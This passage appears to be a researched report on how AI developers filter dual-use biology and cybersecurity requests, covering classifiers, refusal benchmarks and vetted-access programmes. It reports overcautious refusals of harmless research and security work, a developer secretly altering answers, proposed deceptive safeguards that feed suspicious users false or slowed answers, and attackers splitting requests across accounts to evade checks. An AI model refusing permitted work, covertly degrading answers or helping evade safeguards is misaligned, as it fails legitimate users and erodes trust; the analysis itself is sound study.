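On a larger set of about 9,000 requests, an automated grader scored GPT-5 Thinking 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones. In a separate test of 620 requests related to biological risk, the grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers and 42.7% of o3's.

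The controlled pair is better evidence for the method itself, but its results are more modest. On the biology requests the two models were equally safe, and the one with the new training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were probably less harmful. The experiment supports the claim that a model can become more useful without becoming less safe. GPT-5's larger safety gains may be partly due to its being a stronger model. OpenAI also chose the reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, so they might not recognise a dangerous laboratory detail.

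Later OpenAI models still use this approach. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure of how the model handles difficult requests. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter biology boundary, which the company can switch on in risky situations so that more dual-use questions get a limited answer. Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 at that setting. Other researchers have taken similar approaches, though some keep more of the old refusal behavior. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, leaves the decision to refuse unchanged and tries to make the refusal more informative.

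### Scoring a cybersecurity request

Rules about content are harder to write for computer security, where defenders routinely take the same steps as attackers. Linder and colleagues, from the AI security company Irregular and the University of Zurich, published a framework for such rules in February 2026. Their experts wrote sample requests, rated them ignoring the stated purpose, and looked for pairs with identical ratings that seemed to deserve different treatment. They revised the rating system each time they found such a pair, until they had five dimensions and no obvious counterexamples.

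In one harmless example, a user asks a model to review an organisation's DNS settings, which direct visitors to its website and help other mail servers detect forged email. The user wants more secure settings, or a report on the trade-offs if the model is unsure.

| Dimension | What it measures | Rating of the DNS request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none |
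| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were hostile | Medium |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Practitioner, with roughly 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Quite uncommon |

A developer needs a policy to turn the ratings into an answer. Linder and colleagues offer three as illustrations. The strictest allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it rules out the DNS request, even though the model would contribute nothing to an attack. The other two use all five dimensions and allow it. Linder and colleagues recommend none of them and expect the strictest to block a lot of useful defensive work.

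The framework can also separate requests that older classifications treat alike. Making a program start automatically is routine on an office computer running Windows, and antivirus software would probably notice a malicious program. Doing the same on network equipment is rarer, takes much more expertise and is harder for defenders to detect. A standard catalogue of attack techniques puts both in one category, but the framework rates the second as higher risk.

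The framework's ratings are still expert opinions. Raters disagreed about how much skill some tasks need, and their estimates of how often honest users make a request depended on where they had worked. Linder and colleagues suggest using real data for those estimates. Technical complexity raises a different problem. A sophisticated answer is worth more to inexperienced defenders and inexperienced attackers alike, so a developer still has to decide which of them matters more. The framework makes that choice visible, so someone who disagrees with a refusal can point to the rating or threshold that caused it.

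### Narrow refusals in biology

Biosecurity proposals for narrow refusals apply similar reasoning to a shorter list of dangers. The model would refuse help with particular pathogens and techniques, and with thinking up new weapons, but would still explain general laboratory methods. Those methods could also help an attacker somewhat, but supporters accept that risk because refusing to explain them would burden all of biology. They would concentrate refusals on the knowledge that brings an attacker closest to a weapon. Where the boundary is unclear, the model would lean towards refusing anonymous users and give verified laboratories more help.

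Supporters also point out that even a cautious rule would affect very few users overall, because few people ask about such specialised subjects. But it could often affect virologists, since the list may cover much of their daily work. A developer that looks only at the average refusal rate could miss this problem.

Even a narrow rule can be worded so that it covers more than intended. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits modifying biological agents to "adjust or optimize" properties such as lethality and transmissibility. Read literally, this includes weakening a virus to make a vaccine. The sentence appears under a heading about weapons, so Anthropic presumably doesn't intend that reading, but a classifier that applied the wording literally might block the vaccine maker.

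### What the usage policies allow

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, so its rules can depend on facts the model has no access to. In 2025, Anthropic added a section to its policy on compromising computers and networks, as its models became better at acting on their own. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. That version forbids finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's permission, but expressly allows "security research, testing, or tool development" on a user's own systems, with the owner's authorisation, or under an official scheme for reporting flaws.

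The hospital administrator therefore complies with the policy, but the model cannot confirm who owns the appointment system, so its safeguards may block work that the contract permits. Anthropic acknowledges that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation", and it invites users in security and the life sciences to apply for adjusted safeguards. It also says the policy does not rule out any industry as such.

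The section on weapons has no comparable list of permitted uses. Because it forbids developing weapons but doesn't forbid discussing them, a teacher or policy analyst can infer that their work is allowed. Saying so explicitly would be better, particularly if Anthropic also uses the text to train or instruct its filters.

OpenAI says its usage policies "prohibit malicious activity across these domains", meaning biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It may also act against dual-use work when an account shows signs of malicious intent or keeps moving towards harm. Its separate policy for the model's cybersecurity answers aims to prevent misuse "while enabling beneficial defensive work". But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the standard version of Astra refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows that a flaw is real. Defenders use such programs to decide which flaws to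 fix first, and OpenAI reserves them mainly for users it has checked.

### When harmless answers add up

All these rules work less well when someone divides a project into parts. Each question may be ordinary and each answer may comply with the rule, while the answers together give the person something the developer would never have provided at once. OpenAI warns that users can spread the parts over several conversations, accounts or products. Linder and colleagues consider their framework necessary but, for this reason, insufficient. They cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where checking individual requests was not enough.

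A developer can look for dangerous requests that have been split into smaller questions by examining a longer history of each account. This reduces users' privacy somewhat, and it will produce false alarms because honest research also consists of many related questions. It works less well when someone spreads the questions across different accounts or puts some of them to another company's model.

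The problem is probably worse in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, specific help as things went wrong, so it worries less about a single answer slipping through. Each further question gives the safeguards another chance to catch the person. In cybersecurity, a single answer can sometimes provide most of what a small attack requires.

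### The rule among other safeguards

No rule about answers can catch everything, so developers also use other measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, sorts these measures by function in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

| Function | Example | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Removing weapons-related text from the training data | Useful biology may disappear with it |
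| Behavioural alignment | Training the model to refuse | Clever prompts or further training can defeat it |
| Detection and intervention | Classifiers and monitoring of accounts | They block honest questions and can miss divided ones |
| Access control | Releasing a model in stages or checking identities | Honest users face delays, and attackers can steal identities |
| Ecosystem support | Helping companies that sell DNA to screen orders | Some sellers do not screen |

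The Forum also sorts safeguards by whether they operate in the model, in the software around it, or in wider society. Those in wider society matter most in the long run, because safeguards on one company's model can't stop people from using an equally capable model that another developer releases without them. For example, a DNA seller that checks its orders can refuse a dangerous one whichever model the customer used.

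In July 2025 every Forum member's safety framework mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring. Some other ideas were still experimental, including two that involve deceiving the user. A developer could train a model on plausible but false instructions for dangerous procedures, or could secretly give a suspicious user slow or useless answers. An attacker may waste months on a bad answer, whereas after a refusal they would know to try something else. The Forum warns that both methods could mislead legitimate researchers. A virologist whom the system wrongly suspected might build an experiment on false information and would have no reason to complain to the developer, because nothing would show that a safeguard had intervened.

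## Filtering requests and counting the errors

Unlike those deceptive methods, the classifiers around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 operate openly. When one flags a request, the user sees a notice and a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a *fallback*. A harmless request that a filter blocks is a *false positive*, and a dangerous one that gets through is a *false negative*. False negatives are much harder to count, because users readily report false positives but are unlikely to report that they obtained dangerous help.

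### From a written rule to a fallback

A classifier begins as a set of written principles that separate the content it should block from the content it should allow. Anthropic calls its set a constitution. Staff prepare training examples that fit the principles, train a small AI system on them, and check how it handles test requests. When Anthropic revised its biology classifier in August 2026, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new principles before preparing the examples.

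A trained classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the filter acts. Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1, that a student's question about live vaccines gets 0.05, a vaccine maker's question about growing a weakened strain gets 0.4, and a request for help making a virus spread more easily gets 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 stops only the last of these. But classifiers make mistakes, and another dangerous request might score just 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would stop that request too, but it would also block the vaccine maker's question.

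Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless to be more confident of stopping the dangerous ones. It calls these extra blocked requests a *safety margin*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter was much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

Moving the boundary reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a developer needs a better classifier, one that scores the vaccine maker's request lower and the overlooked dangerous request higher. A report of fewer false positives therefore means little unless the developer also reports the change in false negatives.

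Anthropic has published its rule for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in some detail. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
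| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack, discussing policy | Allow |

Anthropic blocks requests for help with penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a network, because they look the same as requests for help with an unauthorised attack. The last row covers news, policy and general descriptions of cyber activity. Anthropic regards any block there as an error, which protects public debate.

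The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web pages and stored memory. A hospital administrator who asks for a summary of a shared folder might cause a fallback if the folder contains a virology paper. The weaker model's answer is labeled with its name, and that model stays in place for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that switching back may cause another fallback, because the original request is still part of the conversation. The weaker model has its own filters and may also decline. Companies that build Fable into their own software have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

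### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at practical science. In one test, the model underlying Fable 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, a skill that someone could also use to design a dangerous virus. It outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task.

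For the time being, most biology and chemistry requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also caught basic questions, such as what a laboratory result or a symptom might mean. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback, but this average doesn't show how often biologists encountered one.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for most of June after a US export order. When the model returned on 1 July, its cybersecurity filter had an additional classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though the filter later became less strict.

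In August Anthropic rewrote the principles behind the biology classifier, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. Patients, students and doctors benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

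In August, Anthropic presented the 85% figure as a cut in all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions could be accurate if nearly all the fallbacks had come from such requests. Neither includes the false positive rate before or after the change, or guarantees that virologists will see fewer fallbacks. On false negatives, the August announcement says only that Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

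Fable 5.1, released in September, was allowed to look for software flaws, but requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus models. The hospital administrator could now ask Fable to find holes in the appointment system's code. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect the cybersecurity filter to intervene about 60% less often per session. This drop does not measure how much more accurate the classifier had become, because part of it came from no longer blocking searches for flaws.

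Fable 5.2 followed in November with much the same restrictions. On its help page, Anthropic tells users to "expect high fallback rates" in cybersecurity and does not recommend any Fable model for professional biology research. Biology requests fall back to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. A narrow set of requests about building advanced AI models also falls back. Vetted professionals can apply for the less restricted Mythos models.

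On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the aim as ensuring that safety and security measures keep up with development. The pause applies to new models, and Fable 5.2 had already been released.

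The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

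### Why rare attackers mean many false positives

Even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless requests than malicious ones when attackers are rare. In an invented example, users send 10 million biology requests, of which 10 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones would stop about 10 malicious requests and block about 100,000 harmless ones.

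| Invented filter | Malicious requests stopped, on average | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.9 of 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Same, with 85% fewer false positives | 9.9 of 10 | 15,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Looser boundary: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Two independent filters that must both flag a request | 9.8 of 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

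Even with an 85% lower false positive rate, the filter still blocks about 15,000 harmless requests. With a looser boundary, it blocks even fewer harmless requests but lets through one in ten malicious ones. For half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in a million.

Combining two filters looks like the best option in the table, but that result assumes their errors are unrelated. Real filters tend to make the same errors, because a word like "toxin" can cause both to misclassify a request. A developer gains more from a second check that uses different information, such as the account's history. Anthropic says it considers "a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives on its Opus models.

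These proportions also make a single flag very weak evidence against a user. With the first row's numbers, a developer that closed accounts after one flag would punish about 10,000 innocent people for each attacker.

Whether 100,000 wrong blocks are too many depends on how much work they disrupt and how much harm the filter prevents. If each one wastes ten minutes, together they waste about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work. I think that is a small loss compared with a real reduction in the chance of a pandemic. But nobody can say how much a filter reduces that chance, and ten minutes is too low an estimate if a block stops an experiment. A fallback makes a wrong block less disruptive because the user still gets an answer.

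Developers do not know how many malicious requests they receive. They can estimate the share that their filters catch only by using test requests that experts write, and real attackers may word theirs quite differently.

### Refusal rates in RefusalBench

Outside researchers can at least send the same requests to many models and compare the results. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with nearly the same wording but different targets. The target was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a fairly dangerous organism, or a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. In May 2026, they sent all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

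A high refusal rate was poor evidence that a model was careful. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the highest rate, but it refused 91.5% of the tasks about human proteins and 95.3% of the riskiest ones, so it was refusing protein design in general. Weidener and colleagues therefore subtracted the refusal rate for human proteins from the rate for the riskiest targets, a measure called Youden's J. A model that refused all of the riskiest tasks and none of the human protein tasks would score 1, and one that refused everything would score 0.

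| Model | Refused, human proteins | Refused, riskiest targets | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

The two Claude models show how a safeguard can become stricter without catching any additional dangerous requests. Opus 4.6 already refused every task about the riskiest targets. Opus 4.7 refused every prompt that Opus 4.6 had refused and 23 more, 21 of them about human proteins.

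Yet Youden's J assumes that a model should refuse the riskiest version, which is debatable because those prompts describe legitimate research. One is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards a treatment. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly sought to make something more harmful, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused those 96% of the time. If those are the prompts a model should refuse, Gemini's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92. Grok still comes first, but most of the ranking below it depends on which research people think the public should get help with.

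Simple counts of refusals also miss partial answers. Gemini gave hedged or incomplete help with 64% of the riskiest tasks, but that figure doesn't show whether the help was a good general explanation, as OpenAI intends its safe completions to be, or dangerous help with a warning attached.

### Hidden hazards and provider filters

*RefusalBench* names the target in every prompt, which makes filtering fairly easy. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) included 46 "Red-Team" tasks that look like ordinary research, where the hazard becomes clear only when the model examines attached data. In one, a user wants help producing an unnamed protein, and the attached sequence belongs to a toxin. A further 61 tasks, labelled "Routine", come from published research but contain alarming words. One concerns proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, a task that resembles antivenom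 research.

The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use files and tools. These refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with hidden hazards. Nearly all of them refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. In the base-rate example, a flag from such a system would make a request slightly less likely to be dangerous.

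Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had examined anything. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hidden hazards, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests a common cause. Wintermute and colleagues think it was the surface wording. *RefusalBench* has similar evidence for Anthropic's models, where 2,218 of 2,223 refusals cited safety policy as the main reason, as one would expect from a filter with a few standard messages.

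A model that examines the data could in principle do better than a filter that checks only the words. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, up from 13%. The gain is small, and the sample is also small because the providers' filters had already stopped so many requests.

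The routine tasks also carry some risk, and Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that an ideal model would perform all of them. They argue that refusing them is a stricter standard than the journals applied when they reviewed and published the original work. The journals' standard is reasonable for a tool used by laboratories, but perhaps lenient for an anonymous user, who has passed none of the checks that a published scientist has.

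### BioTIER

SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests for both kinds of error on a larger scale, using 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. A model open to the general public should refuse 398 of them. Of these, 249 concern catastrophic harm and 149 concern research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. A model should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, though many deliberately come close to dangerous subjects.

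The 52 models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous prompts. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless ones, and the lowest rate was 76.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both the highest refusal rate for dangerous prompts and the lowest answer rate for harmless ones. Its mistakes clustered near the boundary between the two, in subjects such as virology and biosafety. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that defining that boundary more clearly could correct much of the problem.

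SecureBio repeated the test on four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the original runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, and answered almost as many of the harmless ones as before. Google had apparently added a filter after releasing the model. The refusal rate for dangerous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. A published score can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model's name has not changed.

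One subject accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts wrongly answered by the four models that refused most. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that subject. SecureBio reports this gap but withholds the subject's name for safety.

Developers have begun to report BioTIER scores themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a refusal rate of 64.6% on the dangerous prompts and ranks the model second of 13. That rate would have placed far below second among the 52 models SecureBio tested, so the rank means little without knowing which other models were included.

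### What refusal tests can show about safety

A model's refusal rate can vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the tasks about human proteins in *RefusalBench* but about 21% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, probably because *RefusalBench* tasks involve professional design work, while BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly shorter and more conceptual. A student and a protein engineer could therefore give very different but accurate accounts of the same filter.

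Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain. It refused almost everything in *RefusalBench* but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. Differences in how the model was accessed, what instructions it was given or how its answers were scored might explain some of the gap. Weidener and colleagues found that changing the opening instruction could shift refusal rates by less than 7 percentage points in two Anthropic models, but by 27 to 87 points in the three models they checked from other companies.

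None of these tests measures uplift. BioTIER counts an answer as a failure if it contains the substance of what the user requested, even if it is wrong, so a weak model that gives useless instructions scores as badly as a strong one that gives good ones. *RefusalBench* and BioTIER also use single direct questions, while a real project would involve many questions and laboratory work. A low refusal rate for dangerous prompts shows that a safeguard is missing, but a determined attacker might still get past the safeguards of a model that refuses most of them.

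The published results for Anthropic cover its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, so they cannot show whether the August changes to Fable 5's filter let more dangerous requests through.

### Lost research, lost trust and earlier release

Scientists increasingly use models to run long sequences of steps, and a refusal at any step can end the job. If a filter wrongly stops 5% of steps, a ten-step job will finish only about 60% of the time. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of protein-design work in which three of six leading models refused every task. Laboratories then have to choose a model that will do the work, and the most carefully filtered model may lose its users to one with weaker safeguards.

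Security staff had similar complaints about Fable 5. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO in June that the filter had rerouted routine work on detecting attacks, responding to them and examining the evidence. Anthropic's rule lists incident response as a benign use, so at least some of these were errors under that rule.

Other critics objected to restricting these abilities at all. Writing about Fable 5's limits on AI research, one critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress". This objection would apply even to a filter that made no mistakes.

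The greatest damage to trust came from a restriction users could not see. At launch, Anthropic changed how Fable 5 handled some questions about AI research without telling the people who asked them. Two days later it replaced this with a visible classifier like those for biology and cybersecurity. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* welcomed the quick correction but said it did not fully restore trust. Once users know that a company has secretly altered answers, they have reason to wonder whether any later poor answer was altered too.

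A smaller complaint is that Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology filter blocks before the model has written anything. Anthropic does this to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says that false positives are rarest in the categories where it charges. A student may still be charged for an innocent question blocked by mistake, and Anthropic's help page doesn't give a false positive rate, so readers can't judge how often this happens.

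Anthropic's main defence of the broad filter is that it allowed an earlier release. Making the filter more precise first would have delayed general access to Fable 5 "by weeks or months", including for people who used it for other work. This is a good argument in Fable's case, because a biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 got the model they would have been using anyway and was little worse off than before the launch. It does not justify Opus 4.7's refusals of harmless tasks that the previous version had performed.

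The November pause reverses the choice Anthropic made in June. The company now intends to improve its filters before releasing its next models, instead of releasing them behind a very broad filter and narrowing it afterwards. The delay will affect every user, whereas the June launch mainly disadvantaged biologists and security staff.

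## Giving vetted users fuller access

Broad filters hinder biologists and security staff most because their normal work resembles an attacker's. A more accurate filter would help them only up to a point. A request to break into a hospital's network can be worded the same way whether or not the hospital hired the person who typed it, and a question about a virus can come from a vaccine laboratory or an anonymous account. Developers have therefore started to check who is asking. In *trusted access* programmes, they give people or organisations that pass these checks a model with fewer restrictions.

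### Access controls for a model's answers

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the case for vetting users with a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Immunologists need the answer for ordinary research, but a series of such questions could also add up to a project that the model would refuse if someone described it openly. If the model treats everyone the same, it must either help some attackers or block the immunologists. The conversation may contain clues about the user's purpose, but the user can invent those much more easily than an identity document or a biosafety certificate.

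In Wybitul's proposal, experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk, and the developer decides what proof a user must supply for each. Basic biology might be open to everyone, while gene-editing protocols might require an identity check and information on viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. Software then determines which category an answer belongs to and whether the user has supplied the proof. If the category is clear and the user hasn't supplied the proof, the model refuses and explains which check would unlock the answer. In a borderline case, the system might allow the answer but log it or send it for review. Wybitul says a commercial identity check costs under $2 per user.

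Wybitul argues that if a developer asks for proof only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users can only gain, since they can either accept the refusal as before or get verified. This is right as long as the rules for unverified users stay the same. But a developer whose professional customers have separate access will hear fewer complaints about its public filter and has less reason to narrow it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", though it also promises fewer false positives for people writing secure code.

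Requiring verification for answers that are now open to everyone would burden some users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, compared with about 0.5% that one existing type of filter wrongly refuses. But nearly all of that 0.85% would come from people in a few fields. The paper is a proposal and includes no tests with users.

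### From application to removal

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* describes how such a system worked in early December 2026. Suppose the hospital administrator from the earlier examples wants to confirm a suspected hole in the appointment system, and the public model refuses to help.

The hospital submits one application for the whole organisation, with its legal name, address and business registration number. The person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. They also describe its security work and attest that the hospital uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the credentials that let software use the model) at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

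This gets the hospital *Defense Access*, the lowest of three tiers, which covers responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming flaws. If the administrator wants to attempt a break-in, the hospital needs *Red Team Access*. For that, it has to document its security programme, name its testing team and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also has to show that the team is competent, for example with professional certificates or a redacted report of earlier work. The third tier, *Specialized Access*, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic and the US government review those applicants together.

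Approval to use a less restricted model normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. If a hospital hires a testing firm, the firm has to apply for its own approval and then get a second one to work for clients. The hospital would usually receive a report without using the model itself.

After a hospital with an enterprise account is approved, an administrator must assign the access to particular staff before any filters loosen. Red Team Access allows up to 75 people and Specialized Access up to 25. Only the cybersecurity filters change, so a virologist at the hospital gets no extra help with biology. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference, along with any request that states a malicious purpose.

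Anthropic normally records what approved users do, and people may review activity that its automated systems flag. It can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees violations. Rejected applicants can keep using the public models and can reapply after seven days.

The programme had a single level of access before October. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into a block in Claude Code, registering, and getting approval for dual-use work a few days later.

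### The programmes compared

OpenAI's main programme is for biology. On 16 April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialised model for US business customers, with Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the first users. OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related scheme that pays for access by developers of defences against epidemics, including Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is building software to screen DNA orders. The same announcement extended access to some US and allied government bodies.

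Anthropic's equivalent for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, is newer. Anthropic said in August that it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government.

| Programme | Dates in 2026 | Who can get access | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Running by April, three tiers from 6 October | Organisations, and individuals in the lowest tier | Defensive work, then penetration testing and exploit writing in higher tiers | Destructive attacks, extortion, stated malicious intent, and whatever the biology filters cover |
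| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | First participants by August | Life science professionals, at first only in US organisations | Mythos 5.1 for professional research and development | Whatever Anthropic's other safeguards cover |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | 16 April in the US, 11 September worldwide | Organisations doing legitimate research with a public benefit | Advanced biology questions | Help with biological weapons and malicious hacking |
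| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | By early June | Developers of defences in any country, selected US and allied government bodies | GPT-Rosalind, with OpenAI paying for the developers | As for GPT-Rosalind |
| OpenAI, trusted access for cybersecurity | In use by September, with GPT-6 Astra | Users whom OpenAI has checked | Proof-of-concept exploits, which the standard model refuses to write | Malicious activity |

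### A biology model trained not to refuse

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on life science data. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers as they appear. The main safeguard is vetting customers. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and it keeps GPT-5.5's limits on hacking.

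Customers probably benefit more from being refused less often than from the model's extra training. On OpenAI's test of general life science research, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.8%. The gap was larger on finding faults in laboratory protocols (53.3% against 44.1%), but the specialised model did slightly worse on virology problems (51.2% against 53.7%), which OpenAI explains by saying it did not train the model specifically on virology. Refusals hinder scientists far more than these differences in score, since GPT-5.5 turned down more than half of the tasks about ordinary human proteins in *RefusalBench*. The system card gives no refusal rate for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, so outsiders cannot confirm how many of these tasks it would perform.

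This similarity in skill also limits what the vetting can achieve. Wybitul explains that separate models for different users can resist attacks well, because no prompt can extract knowledge that the public model lacks, although maintaining dozens of versions would be impractical. But GPT-5.5, the public model, has most of GPT-Rosalind's knowledge. An attacker who is refused access to GPT-Rosalind can still try to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, so OpenAI needs those safeguards as well as the vetting.

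Without a real-time filter, OpenAI may notice misuse only after the model has answered. It looks for signs of misuse using automated classifiers, account activity and information from customers, and specialists review some of the riskier cases. Late detection is easier to accept in biology than in cybersecurity, because an attacker seeking biological help would probably have to come back many times. It therefore makes sense that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 still refuses to help with hacking, especially since a drug company has little need for attack code from a biology model.

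Anthropic instead gives approved users the same model the public uses but changes the filters around it, so it can loosen them by different amounts for the hospital's administrator and for a professional testing team.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

A passport and a business registration establish who someone is, but not what they intend to do. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The case suggests that a scientific career doesn't guarantee that a project is harmless, but it isn't evidence that vetting failed, because the scientists may have been using the ordinary models.

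Stolen accounts are the easier problem. From 15 December 2026, even Anthropic's lowest tier requires phishing-resistant login and bans long-lived API keys, which an attacker could copy and use for months. The upper tiers also require devices the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic.

These measures do little against an employee who has a legitimate login. The upper tiers also require background checks, but Anthropic asks the organisation to attest to them. OpenAI similarly expects its customers to run their own insider-risk controls and to give access only to staff who need it. A good employer probably knows its staff better than an AI company could, but a single careless one could give access to someone who would misuse it.

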